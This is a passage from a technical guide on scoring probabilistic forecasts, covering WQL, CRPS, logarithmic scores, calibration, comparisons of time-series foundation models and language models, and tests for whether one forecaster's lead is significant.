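WQL divides by the outcomes too, but only once, after adding up all the losses. Every forecaster has the same denominator on a given dataset, so ranking them by WQL is the same as ranking them by total pinball loss. Averaging WQL over several datasets weights the datasets differently than adding up their pinball losses would, which can change the overall winner.

The common total gives less protection when it covers fewer outcomes. If a benchmark computes WQL separately for each series and each series has only one future month, each loss is divided by its own outcome, so the average over thousands of series is improper again. Longer horizons reduce the problem because no single month then has much effect on the denominator.

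Scaling by a denominator from past data keeps the score proper, since the forecaster can't influence or hedge against a number that is already known. The evaluator can divide the CRPS by the naive forecast's average error on the history, as MASE does for the absolute error, but the denominator can be unstable, as it can in MASE. Dividing by a baseline's score on the test period, as most skill scores do, is strictly speaking improper. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) mention this in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* and add that forecasters consider the practice largely unproblematic. That seems right for averages over many outcomes.

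### Scoring the logarithms

The other way to deal with scale is to take logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before scoring them. If the 0.9 quantile is 120 and the shop sells 150, the pinball loss on the log scale is 0.9 × ln(150/120), or 0.20. A quantile of 12 and sales of 15 would also score 0.20.

This keeps the score proper. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the outcomes, so the 0.9 quantile of log sales is the logarithm of the 0.9 quantile of sales, and an honest forecaster has nothing to adjust. For CRPS, a change of variable in the integral gives

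$$\text{CRPS}(F_{\log},\ln y) = \int_0^\infty \frac{1}{z}\,\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[y\le z]\bigr)^2\,dz.$$

Taking logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before computing the CRPS is equivalent to weighting each threshold $z$ by $1/z$, which keeps the score proper. Multiplying the CRPS by $1/y$, where $y$ is the outcome, makes it improper, and so does taking the logarithm of the CRPS itself. When Bosse and colleagues took the logarithm of the CRPS for simulated outcomes whose logarithms had a standard deviation of 1, the forecast that scored best had a standard deviation of 0.9, so it was overconfident.

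For a point forecast, the log-scale CRPS is the absolute log ratio of forecast to outcome. Bosse and colleagues describe it as a probabilistic counterpart of sMAPE, because the log ratio stays close to sMAPE even when forecast and outcome differ by a factor of two or three. It is also easy to interpret in an epidemic, because the log error of a point forecast is the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the forecast horizon.

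Taking logarithms makes scores comparable across series of different sizes only when the spread of the outcomes grows in proportion to their level. If sales follow a Poisson distribution, the spread grows with the square root of the level, so slow sellers get the highest scores on the log scale. Taking square roots instead makes the scores comparable, and the score is still proper for the same reason as with logarithms.

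The usual way to handle zeros is to add a constant $a$ to every forecast and outcome before taking logs. This hardly affects values above about $5a$. A tiny $a$ gives the smallest series the most weight, while a huge $a$ gives the same ranking as the original scale. With $a=1$, a forecast whose intervals reach down to zero can look extremely wide on the log scale and be penalized for it.

### What logarithms changed on COVID-19 forecasts

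Bosse and colleagues computed the weighted interval score for forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, both on the original counts and after adding 1 and taking logarithms. They used seven models that had forecast weekly cases and deaths in 32 countries, one to four weeks ahead, between March 2021 and December 2022.

The count and log scales mostly ranked the models in the same order for any single forecast. When scores were averaged over countries and dates, the models' relative scores differed considerably between the two scales, and agreement fell as the horizon grew. The Hub's own ensemble, which combines the submitted forecasts, came first on both scales. Another model, which often overshot, moved up on the log scale for case forecasts, because overshooting a peak is a large error in counts but only a moderate one as a ratio. The Hub's simple baseline moved down because it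 often gave a substantial probability to zero cases.

The two scales also emphasise different parts of a wave. On the original counts, models were penalised most for predicting further growth after a wave had peaked. On the log scale, they were penalised more for missing the start of a wave, while numbers were still low. A hospital planning beds for the peak therefore has reason to use the counts, and an agency that wants early warning has reason to use the log scale.

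The evidence comes from seven models and one disease. The researchers also removed about 13% of the observations as anomalies and less than 0.2% of each model's forecasts for being wildly wrong. They say a normal evaluation should keep such forecasts, and keeping them would probably have affected scores on the original scale most.

### The logarithmic score, and when to prefer it to CRPS

The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome:

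$$\text{LogS}(F,y) = -\ln f(y).$$

The logarithmic score is strictly proper and depends only on the density the forecast gave to the value that occurred. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, points out that it is essentially the only proper score for continuous outcomes with this property, and that its differences are easy to interpret. If one forecaster's average score is lower than another's by ln 2, or 0.69, the first typically gave the outcomes twice the density.

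We can now score the full distributions from the two original kettle forecasters over their four months. They issued the same point forecasts, but with standard deviations of 50 and 10. The table adds a third version with a standard deviation of 21, about the size of the actual misses.

| Standard deviation | 80% interval score | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 128 | 15.2 | 4.92 |
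| 10 | 105 | 14.9 | 5.47 |
| 21 | 62 | 12.6 | 4.47 |

The version with a standard deviation of 21 is best in every column. The cautious and overconfident forecasters have nearly the same CRPS, but the cautious one has a clearly better logarithmic score. If a forecast is a bell curve with the right spread, its expected CRPS is 0.56 standard deviations, which is 28 for the cautious forecaster and 5.6 for the overconfident one. Both actually scored about 15, which suggests that the cautious forecaster's spread is too wide and the overconfident one's is too narrow, though four months are weak evidence.

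The two scores differ mainly in the tails. Suppose September sales had been 700 against the forecast of 530. The CRPS for that month would be 142 for the cautious forecaster and 164 for the overconfident one, close to the miss of 170. The logarithmic scores would be about 11 and 148, a gap large enough for that month alone to decide the comparison. If a forecast gives zero density to the outcome that occurs, its logarithmic score is infinite. The organisers of the FluSight influenza challenge limited such penalties by cutting the score off at a fixed value, but Bracher and colleagues note that this makes the score improper.

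Bracher and colleagues also give a case in which the less useful forecast gets the better logarithmic score. One forecast of hospital beds has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, another has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27, and the hospital turns out to need 190. The first forecast gets the better logarithmic score because its wider spread puts slightly more probability at 190. The second gets the better weighted interval score, 88 against 104, where lower is better. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 118 beds using the first forecast and 128 using the second.

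Du objects to rewarding closeness in this way. Suppose one toaster forecast spreads its probability evenly over sales of 0 to 20 and 90 to 110, and another over 45 to 65 and 135 to 155. If the shop sells 55, the first forecast gets the better CRPS, 20.8 against 23.3, although only the second gave 55 any probability. CRPS is lowest when the outcome equals the forecast's median, even if the forecast gives the median no probability. The objection matters most when distributions have separate peaks, and it will rarely come up for kettles.

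The differences between forecasters' logarithmic scores also don't depend on the scale of the variable, because changing its units or taking its logarithm shifts every forecaster's score by the same amount. CRPS, by contrast, can reverse the ranking of two forecasters when an evaluator switches from wind speed to wind power, which depends on the cube of the speed.

Du recommends always reporting the logarithmic score. That isn't possible for a model that outputs only quantiles, because nine quantiles don't determine a density. The choice for such a model is between WQL and the interval score. When a full density is available, the logarithmic score suits a user who could be ruined by one badly misjudged extreme, such as an insurer. CRPS suits a user whose losses grow in proportion to the miss, such as most shops. Proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently no matter how much data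 there is, so the evaluator should choose a score before seeing the results.

The score a model was trained on is a poor basis for choosing the score to evaluate it with. Landsgesell and colleagues fine-tuned TabPFN, a foundation model for tabular data, on several proper scores and evaluated each version on all of them. The version trained on a given score often didn't rank first on that score. The version trained on a variant of CRPS that uses the square root of distances ranked among the best across that whole family of scores, including CRPS.

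## Why the metrics rank forecasters differently

Suppose a sandwich shop in an office district sells 100 sandwiches on an average day. Expected sales vary with the number of desks that office workers book for the next day, with a standard deviation of 10. Weather and chance add unpredictable variation, also with a standard deviation of 10. Three forecasters each issue a bell curve for the next day's sales.

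- Forecaster A uses the bookings, so the curve has the right centre, but states a standard deviation of only 2.
- Forecaster B ignores the bookings and issues the long-run distribution every day, with a centre of 100 and a standard deviation of 14.1.
- Forecaster C uses the bookings and states the correct standard deviation, 10.

| Score (long-run value) | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
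| sMAPE | 8% | 11% | 8% | A and C tie, then B |
| PCE | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | B and C tie, then A |
| WQL | 7.3% | 8.7% | 6.2% | C, A, B |
| CRPS | 7.01 | 7.98 | 5.64 | C, A, B |
| Logarithmic score | 14.1 | 4.07 | 3.72 | C, B, A |

sMAPE depends only on the centre of each curve. A and C issue the same centres and miss by 8 sandwiches on average. B misses by 11, because B's errors include everything the bookings could have explained.

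PCE depends only on how often sales fall below each quantile. Over a long period, a tenth of outcomes fall below B's 0.1 quantile and a tenth below C's, so both score zero, although only C's forecasts distinguish busy days from quiet ones. A's 80% intervals extend 2.6 sandwiches either way but contain only 20% of outcomes.

### Why two proper scores disagree about A and B

C forecasts the true distribution given everything that could be known, so every proper score ranks C first in the long run. Propriety doesn't determine the order of A and B, because neither forecasts that distribution.

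The decomposition in the previous section shows where the two scores differ. B's score consists only of the uncertainty part, because B always issues the long-run distribution. A's score improves because its forecasts use the bookings, but worsens because they are overconfident.

| | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| B's score | 7.98 | 4.07 |
| Gain from knowing the bookings | 2.34 | 0.35 |
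| Cost of A's overconfidence | 1.37 | 10.39 |

CRPS and the logarithmic score both reward information and penalise overconfidence, but they weight the two very differently. Under CRPS, A gains more from its knowledge than it loses from overconfidence, whereas under the logarithmic score the gain is about a thirtieth of the loss.

As with the kettle forecasters, the difference comes mostly from bad days. Suppose the bookings point to 110 sandwiches and the shop sells 130. A miss this large happens about one day in twenty. A's CRPS is 18.9, slightly less than its miss of 20, and B's is 22.2 because B's forecast was centred 30 below actual sales. The logarithmic score squares the miss measured in stated standard deviations, which is ten for A, so A scores 51.6 against B's 5.8.

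On CRPS, A would tie with B by issuing a point forecast, and would beat B with any stated standard deviation up to 28. On the logarithmic score, A beats B only if it states a standard deviation between about 6 and 21. B would beat A on CRPS too if the bookings moved expected sales by a standard deviation of less than 7.4 instead of 10.

### Seven models on six datasets

Adler and colleagues (ICLR 2026) found similar reversals among real forecasters. They compared five foundation models, used without further training, with two baselines fitted to each dataset. The foundation models were Chronos-Bolt, Moirai 2.0, TimesFM, TiRex and YingLong, and the baselines were ARIMA and the neural network N-BEATS. The data covered hourly online reviews, daily shop sales, blood glucose every five minutes, heart rate every second, daily crime reports in New York and monthly US patent filings. Each model forecast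 64 steps ahead. As a control, the researchers added artificial series, one of which was pure noise.

In the table, relative width is the study's measure of sharpness, and the long-run distribution scores 1. The study's WQL sums over the nine quantile levels instead of averaging, so its figures aren't comparable with the sandwich forecasters' WQL.

| Data | Forecaster | MASE | PCE | WQL | Relative width |
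|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | ARIMA | 0.704 | 0.122 | not given | 2.03 |
| Pure noise | TimesFM | 0.707 | 0.004 | not given | 1.00 |
| Pure noise | N-BEATS | 0.926 | 0.072 | not given | 1.12 |
| Glucose | ARIMA | 5.958 | 0.141 | 56.3 | 1.97 |
| Glucose | TiRex | 5.841 | 0.031 | 56.6 | 0.91 |
| Crime | N-BEATS | 0.767 | 0.103 | 37.8 | 0.55 |
| Crime | YingLong | 0.761 | 0.014 | 40.4 | 0.25 |

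On pure noise, ARIMA had the best MASE of the seven forecasters and the worst PCE. The lowest expected MASE on noise is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.707, because the naive forecast's error contains two random draws and the best forecast's error contains one. ARIMA and all five foundation models came within 0.003 of that limit, so ARIMA's first place on MASE is luck. Its intervals were twice as wide as they should have been. A bell curve with double the correct spread has a PCE of 0.11, which accounts for nearly all of ARIMA's 0.122. The extra width doesn't affect MASE, which doesn't use the spread.

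ARIMA's large calibration error may come from the set-up rather than ARIMA itself. A model fitted to only 64 values of pure noise should estimate their spread to within about 10%. *Foundation or Formula?* tested AutoARIMA on nine simulated processes and found that the coverage of its intervals missed the target by 6.6 percentage points on average, against 4.7 for TimesFM-3. Adler and colleagues found a much larger gap. Their comparison is weak evidence that foundation models are better calibrated than ARIMA in general, but it still shows that a model with accurate point forecasts can have a large calibration error.

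On the glucose data, ARIMA had the best WQL of the seven models, narrowly ahead of TiRex, but its PCE was more than four times TiRex's. On the crime data, N-BEATS ranked first on WQL and sixth on PCE, while YingLong ranked first on PCE and sixth on WQL.

An experiment on output formats in the same study isolates the effect of spread more cleanly. Adler and colleagues kept the body of each foundation model fixed and trained several new output layers for it. One produced quantiles, one a bell curve, and others distributions with heavier tails or a mixture of shapes. Point accuracy was very similar for all of them, but calibration differed because the models with a bell-curve output consistently gave intervals that were too wide. Ranking the versions by MASE would have shown almost no difference between them.

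### A correlation of 0.90 that vanishes within each dataset

The foundation models' MASE and PCE had a correlation of 0.90 across datasets, but Adler and colleagues found no correlation between them across individual series within a dataset. Seeing only the 0.90 might lead a reader to conclude that accurate models are also calibrated.

The correlation between MASE and PCE across datasets mostly reflects the patents data, which were hard for every model. The five foundation models averaged a MASE of 13.7 and a PCE of 0.20 there. Calculated from the models' average scores on each of the six datasets, the correlation is 0.91 with the patents data and about 0.2 without them. On glucose, the foundation models' errors were about six times those of the naive forecast, partly because MASE compares forecasts up to five hours ahead with changes over five minutes. Yet their PCE was 0.05 or lower.

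On the patents data, ARIMA also had a large calibration error that was not visible from interval coverage. Its intervals contained nearly the right share of outcomes, with a centered calibration error of only 0.031, but its PCE was 0.247.

### Language models' intervals

Large language models can also forecast, and they usually give ranges. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 of them on 1,000 questions about future numbers in the news, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. Each question asks for a single number, and the questions cover many subjects rather than one time series, so the test draws more on general knowledge than on reading past data. Each model could search a collection of news articles before giving a 90% prediction interval.

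No model reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest with 61.5%. Coverage fell as the answers got larger. For most models, it was above 80% for answers between 1 and 10 and below 65% for answers above 100,000.

Qin and Andriushchenko also computed the interval score on the logarithms of the numbers, and it ranked the models differently than coverage did. Opus 4.6 covered 73.6% of outcomes and scored 7.00, while GPT-5.4 covered 75.3% and scored 7.32 (lower scores are better). GPT-5.1 also had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 but a better score. In a simpler test without the search tool, Opus 4.5 on its highest reasoning setting covered 72.6% and scored 6.74, while GPT-5.1 on its lowest covered 77.1% and scored 7.43.

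Coverage counts near and distant misses the same, but the interval score for a 90% interval adds a penalty of 20 times the distance between the outcome and the interval. Assuming natural logarithms, a forecaster whose intervals always contained the outcome, but whose upper bound was always 1,000 times the lower bound, would score 6.9. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 both scored slightly worse than that, so a minority of very large misses probably accounts for much of their scores.

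Prompt wording also affects the results. When the prompt left out the 90% level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and its score worsened from 7.32 to 11.44. A fair comparison of two models therefore requires prompts that state the same level.

These results date from April 2026 and go up to GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger models have come out since, but testing them on the same questions would not be fair, because the answers appeared between September 2025 and January 2026 and may be in their training data. Qin and Andriushchenko included only models whose training data ended before September 2025 for this reason. Newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company, so 79.1% may no longer be the highest.

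In an earlier study, *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues had language models continue actual time series written out as digits. GPT-4 did worse than the older GPT-3, partly because of how it splits numbers into tokens and partly because its uncertainty was less well calibrated. The researchers suspected that training on human feedback had worsened its calibration.

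### Where the rankings agree

On the main public leaderboards, the best models tend to lead on every score. GIFT-Eval is a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks that reports MASE and CRPS relative to the seasonal naive forecast. In the GIFT-Eval table that Meyer and colleagues published in September 2026, TimesFM-3 came first on both scores, Granite-PatchTST-FM second and their own t0-beta third. Across the table's 18 foundation models, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.97. A month later, *Timestral* (2026) reported that the largest and second-largest models in its family ranked first and second on both a point score and a distribution score in each of three benchmarks.

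Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), who built the TIME benchmark from data that earlier benchmarks had rarely used, also found the same three models leading on both scores. They warn that agreement between the scores can mislead, because on series that vary a lot, foundation models often forecast a nearly flat line, which can get a competitive MASE and CRPS without capturing any of the movement.

The M4 competition in 2018 gave a similar result with older methods. Its organisers ranked point forecasts and 95% prediction intervals separately. Slawek Smyl won both rankings, and a team led by Pablo Montero-Manso came second in both.

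As expected from the sandwich example, C comes first or joint first on every score because it has both the best information and the right spread.

The agreement extends well below the top partly because CRPS changes little when the spread is slightly wrong. If a forecast is a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 10% too small, its 80% intervals contain only 75% of outcomes, but its expected CRPS rises by just 0.3%. By comparison, the CRPS gap between first and third place on GIFT-Eval was 4%. So among models with roughly the right spread, differences in CRPS mostly reflect how well each model places the centre, which MASE also measures.

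Models with similar CRPS can differ noticeably in calibration. On a sample of 12 GIFT-Eval tasks, Meyer and colleagues found that the 80% intervals of Chronos-2 contained 74.4% of outcomes and those of their smaller model, t0-alpha, contained 79.8%. Chronos-2 has the better CRPS on the full benchmark.

The next table combines their GIFT-Eval scores with the PCE figures from *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, which pools all horizons and covers only the 55 short-horizon tasks.

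| Model | MASE | CRPS | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.698 | 0.485 | 0.064 |
| TiRex | 0.716 | 0.489 | 0.050 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.705 | 0.490 | 0.074 |
| TabPFN-TS | 0.771 | 0.544 | 0.063 |
| Sundial | 0.750 | 0.559 | 0.147 |

The five forecasters rank in a different order in each column. Sundial resembles forecaster A. Its central forecasts are more accurate than TabPFN-TS's, but its 80% intervals contain only 40% of outcomes, and its CRPS is worse. TimesFM-2.5 likewise has a better MASE than TiRex but a worse PCE, and its CRPS is very slightly worse.

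Models that issue no distribution show the largest reversals. *KALEIDO* (2026) adapts VisionTS, an image model repurposed for forecasting, and compares several models on GIFT-Eval. VisionTS and an early version of Moirai nearly tied on relative MASE, at 0.899 and 0.901. Moirai did better on CRPS, scoring 0.610 to VisionTS's 0.786, because it submits a distribution and VisionTS submits a single number. The adapted model improved on VisionTS by 7.4% in MASE and 19.3% in CRPS, and part of the CRPS gain came from submitting nine quantiles.

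Forecasters with nearly equal scores can also swap ranks when the metric changes. On *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a continually updated benchmark, TimesFM-2.5 narrowly led on squared error, winning 68.0% of its comparisons while Chronos-2 won 66.8% of its own. Chronos-2 led on CRPS, but that ranking used a different set of opponents.

### Does WQL mislead about calibration?

Several earlier papers reported that foundation models had better CRPS or WQL than ARIMA and N-BEATS, and concluded that the foundation models were better calibrated. Adler and colleagues object that these scores mix calibration with sharpness, citing a proof in a 2021 paper by Youngseog Chung and colleagues. They add that the scores can favour sharpness over calibration, and that WQL often tracks MASE closely across the series in a dataset. On the glucose data, ARIMA had the best WQL of the seven models but the worst PCE,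 so using WQL to measure calibration would wrongly rank it first.

Gneiting and colleagues' 2007 paper on calibration and sharpness treats proper scores as a way to judge both properties together. These scores were not designed to isolate calibration. In the sandwich example, WQL ranks A ahead of the perfectly calibrated B, which is the right order if the user wants a good distribution overall.

The two positions are compatible, since both accept that WQL mixes accuracy and calibration. Adler and colleagues are right about the earlier papers, because a lower WQL doesn't prove better calibration. Their case is stronger because a slightly wrong spread raises WQL so little that any modest gain in accuracy will hide the increase.

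Their suggestion that WQL leans towards sharpness is less convincing. Narrowing a correct distribution never improves a forecaster's WQL. Cutting C's stated standard deviation from 10 to 2 would turn it into A and worsen its WQL from 6.2% to 7.3%. Their own examples don't fit the explanation either. ARIMA's intervals on the glucose data were the widest of the seven, and N-BEATS's on the crime data were about twice as wide as those of any foundation model. A score that favoured narrow intervals would have penalised both.

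A more likely cause is how the two metrics weight misses. PCE counts every outcome equally, however far it falls from the quantile, while WQL gives large misses more weight. Wide intervals could therefore improve a model's WQL on a few large swings in blood glucose but worsen its PCE on the rest of the data. Splitting each model's WQL into miscalibration and discrimination would test this, but Adler and colleagues did not do so.

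They also give the best evidence that WQL does respond to calibration. They note that foundation models are not systematically overconfident in the way that image and text models tend to be, and they think this is probably because developers train them to minimise WQL. A loss that ignored calibration could not have that effect. Training on WQL pushes a model towards calibration because its information is fixed at each step, but it can still improve its spread. Two finished models also differ in information, so comparing their WQL does not isolate calibration.

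In practice, researchers with different views of proper scores still check calibration separately. *TinyCast* (2026), a report on a small forecasting model, describes weighted quantile loss (WQL) as scoring sharpness and calibration together, but also reports an interval score and coverage separately. *TabReliBench* (2026), which tests models on ordinary tables instead of time series, concludes that proper scores and direct calibration checks give complementary information.

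### Which ranking to act on

If the user can correct the forecasts before using them, information matters more than calibration. The user would soon see from Forecaster A's record that the 80% intervals catch only 20% of outcomes. Widening the intervals until they catch 80% would make A's forecasts the same as C's. This kind of correction can't help B, who is already perfectly calibrated but lacks the bookings.

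*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration* found that such corrections often work on foundation models. On daily traffic data from Seattle, the 90% intervals of Chronos-2 contained 77% of outcomes before the correction and 91% after it. Averaged over 14 models, pooled PCE fell by 37%. It fell by 58% for Sundial, whose error was mostly in the spread of its forecasts, and by only 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models.

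A single correction for all forecasts can't fix errors in opposite directions. If a model is overconfident about next month and underconfident about tomorrow, widening every interval improves next month's forecasts but worsens tomorrow's. The study proved that the average error measured horizon by horizon can never fall below half of the amount that pooling had hidden. Errors can also depend on the forecast itself. When the smallest Moirai model predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile, and the correction left that pattern almost unchanged. An evaluator should therefore score corrected forecasts on past data before relying on the correction.

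A user who can't adjust the forecasts should rank the forecasters by how well they support the decision at hand. Suppose the sandwich shop loses $9 on each sale it misses and $1 on each sandwich left over, so it stocks the 0.9 quantile. Its average daily cost would be $18 with C, $25 with B and $31 with A. A's 0.9 quantile is so close to the centre that the shop would run out on 40% of days. CRPS and WQL both rank A ahead of B because they average over many quantile levels and A is better at the middle ones. If a missed sale and a leftover sandwich each cost $1, the shop would stock the median, and its average daily cost would be $8 with A or C and $11 with B. A is better than B for quantiles between about 0.15 and 0.85, and worse outside that range. A shop that uses only one quantile should compare forecasters on the pinball loss for that quantile.

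Simulated trading gave yet another ranking. Macrocosm, a company that independently evaluated Meyer and colleagues' models, forecast hourly electricity prices in Texas over 29 months and simulated trades based on the forecasts. The baseline repeated the prices of the latest complete day. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the average daily profit divided by the standard deviation of daily profit, scaled to a year, so higher is better.

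| Forecaster | Mean absolute error | CRPS | Coverage of 80% intervals | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 13.78 | 10.94 | 82% | 1.47 |
| Chronos-2 | 13.90 | 11.11 | 75% | 1.25 |
| t0-beta | 14.46 | 11.37 | 75% | 1.29 |
| t0-alpha | 14.55 | 11.50 | 74% | 1.34 |
| TiRex-2 | 15.22 | 12.08 | 76% | 0.97 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 16.76 | 13.26 | 81% | 0.97 |
| Baseline | 23.57 | none | none | 1.27 |

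Absolute error and CRPS rank the forecasters in the same order. TimesFM-2.5 has the coverage closest to 80%, although it is the worst of the six models on both accuracy scores. The baseline narrowly beats Chronos-2 on the trading results, despite having errors 70% larger.

The trading column deserves less trust than the others. Macrocosm picked the best of five trading rules for each forecaster after seeing the results. A trader who bet the same way every hour, without a forecast, would have had a Sharpe ratio of 0.96, so part of every profit came from a lasting gap between the day-ahead and real-time prices. Still, the trades depended mainly on which of those two prices would be higher. A forecast can miss the real-time price by a wide margin and still get that right, and neither absolute error nor CRPS measures this.

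## Combine, test and report the scores

A shop with many products gets one score per product for each forecaster, and it has to combine those scores to decide which forecaster is best overall.

### Five ways to combine four products

Suppose forecasters P and Q each predict four products. The table gives their mean absolute errors and the errors of the naive forecast.

| Product | Naive | P | Q | P ÷ naive | Q ÷ naive |
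|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettles | 50 | 40 | 35 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Stand mixers | 4 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Toasters | 10 | 16 | 8 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Fans | 100 | 90 | 95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

| Way of combining | P | Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean of the errors | 36.8 | 35.3 | Q |
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios | 0.89 | 0.81 | Q |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 0.73 | 0.81 | P |
| Average rank | 1.5 | 1.5 | tie |
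| Win rate | 50% | 50% | tie |

Kettles and fans dominate the plain mean, as they would a pooled error.

The two averages of ratios differ for mixers and toasters. P's error was a quarter of the naive forecast's on mixers and 60% higher on toasters. The arithmetic mean counts the first as a gain of 0.75 and the second as a loss of 0.60. The geometric mean works with factors, so dividing one error by four far outweighs multiplying another by 1.6.

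The ranking by arithmetic mean also depends on the baseline. If the naive error on toasters had been 40 instead of 10, P's mean ratio would be 0.59 and Q's 0.66, so P would beat Q even though neither forecaster's errors had changed. P would still be 9% ahead of Q on the geometric mean.

For that reason benchmarks often report a skill score built on the geometric mean. If $E_r$ is the forecaster's error on task $r$ and $E_r^{0}$ the baseline's, then over $R$ tasks

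$$\text{skill} = 1-\exp\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\ln\frac{E_r}{E_r^{0}}\right).$$

P's skill is 27% and Q's is 19%. *fev-bench* limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, so that one extremely good or bad result can't dominate the score. If a model crashes on a task, the benchmark uses the baseline's error instead. Skill scores from two benchmarks aren't comparable unless the baselines match. *fev-bench* uses the seasonal naive forecast, while *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) repeats the last value, which is usually easier to beat on seasonal data.

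The geometric mean hides that P does worse than the naive forecast on toasters, so a report should also give the share of series on which each forecaster loses to the baseline. Because the geometric mean takes the logarithm of each task's score, it also rewards slight overconfidence, as taking the logarithm of CRPS does. This effect should be small when each task's score averages hundreds of outcomes, but not when it averages only a few.

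### A third forecaster can reorder the first two

*Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) describes the average rank as a remedy when a few large errors dominate the plain mean. The evaluator ranks the forecasters on each series and averages each forecaster's ranks. P and Q tie, with two first places each. A third forecaster, R, then joins the comparison.

| R's errors on kettles, mixers, toasters, fans | P's average rank | Q's | R's |
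|---|---|---|---|
| R absent | 1.5 | 1.5 | |
| 45, 2, 20, 92 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 38, 4.5, 12, 110 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

R comes last overall in both versions, but its position on individual products determines whether P or Q comes first. In the upper version, R ranks second to P on mixers and fans, which pushes Q down to third. In the lower version, R ranks second to Q on kettles and toasters, which pushes P down to third.

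Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, showed that this can even produce a significant result. In their example, methods A and B each win on 10 of 20 datasets by the same margin, so any test on the pair alone finds no difference. Adding three other methods brought the gap between the average ranks of A and B to 1.5, above the 1.4 that the usual test requires. Researchers can cause this by accident when they enter several weaker versions of their own method, because those versions rank between it and a rival wherever the method wins. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations* (2023) found the same instability among real time-series classifiers, where swapping one competitor for another moved DrCIF ahead of InceptionTime. Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair on its own results, with the sign test or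 the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and correcting for the number of pairs.

The average win rate, the share of all comparisons with rivals that a forecaster wins, looks like a different measure but contains the same information. With $M$ forecasters and an average rank of $\bar{R}$,

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{M-\bar{R}}{M-1}.$$

A win rate of 91.9% against 31 rivals is therefore equivalent to an average rank of 3.5, and adding or removing a rival changes it. A pairwise win rate, which compares only P and Q, avoids this problem but still ignores the size of each win.

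Some leaderboards use an Elo rating, which gives a method more credit for beating strong opponents. Elo and average rank can order methods differently on the same results. Among the twelve methods in *LiveHouse-TS*, TimesFM-2.5 came second on MAPE by average rank but fifth by Elo.

### Test the paired differences

One forecaster will come out ahead in any finite test. To check whether the lead could be luck, the evaluator should look at the difference between the two scores on each case, because both forecasters predict the same easy and hard days.

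In the sandwich shop example, forecaster A knows the bookings but is overconfident, and forecaster B always issues the long-run distribution. A's CRPS is better by 0.97 sandwiches a day on average, and the daily difference has a standard deviation of about 5.9. An observed average difference of 0.97 would therefore be significant at the usual 5% level after about 140 independent days. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated samples would require about 270 days.

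Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test in 1995. Let $d_t$ be the first forecaster's score minus the second's for the forecast made at origin $t$, and let $\bar{d}$ be the average over $n$ origins. For forecasts $h$ steps ahead, the statistic is

$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{n}\left(\hat\gamma_0+2\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\right)}},$$

where $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ origins apart. If the forecasters are equally good on average, the statistic behaves roughly like a draw from a standard bell curve, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. It works for any score, including CRPS and the pinball loss.

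The covariances account for overlap between forecast horizons. Suppose a shop issues a four-week forecast every week for 60 weeks. Neighbouring forecasts share three of their four weeks, so one surprising week affects four consecutive differences. Suppose also that one forecaster's error is 4 kettles lower on average, the differences have a standard deviation of 12, and differences one, two and three weeks apart have correlations of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

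| Calculation | Standard error | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the 60 differences as independent | 1.55 | 2.58 | 0.01 |
| Include the covariances | 2.86 | 1.40 | 0.16 |
| Also correct for the small sample | | 1.32 | 0.19 |

The last row uses Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold's 1997 correction, which multiplies the statistic by $\sqrt{(n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n)/n}$ and compares it with Student's t distribution. After the correction, chance would produce the lead that looked clear about one time in five.

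Another remedy is to avoid the overlap by moving the origin forward a full horizon each time, as Qiao and colleagues do, so that no outcome counts twice. The shop's forecasts would then be less dependent, but it would have 15 instead of 60.

### Resample whole series

With many products, the evaluator can average the score differences across products at each forecast origin and run the Diebold–Mariano test on the resulting series. This accounts for shocks that affect every product in the same week, such as a snowstorm.

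The evaluator can use a bootstrap to check whether a lead would hold with a different choice of products. The bootstrap draws as many products as there are in the test, with replacement, and recomputes the comparison. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval. Each draw must include both forecasters' scores for a product at every date, because drawing individual days would treat neighbouring days as independent, and drawing separately for each forecaster would lose the pairing between their scores.

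The geometric mean of the ratios of P's error to Q's is 0.91. Resampling the four products gives an interval from about 0.43 to 1.66. Four products are too few for a trustworthy interval, but this one extends far enough on both sides of 1 that we can't tell which forecaster is better.

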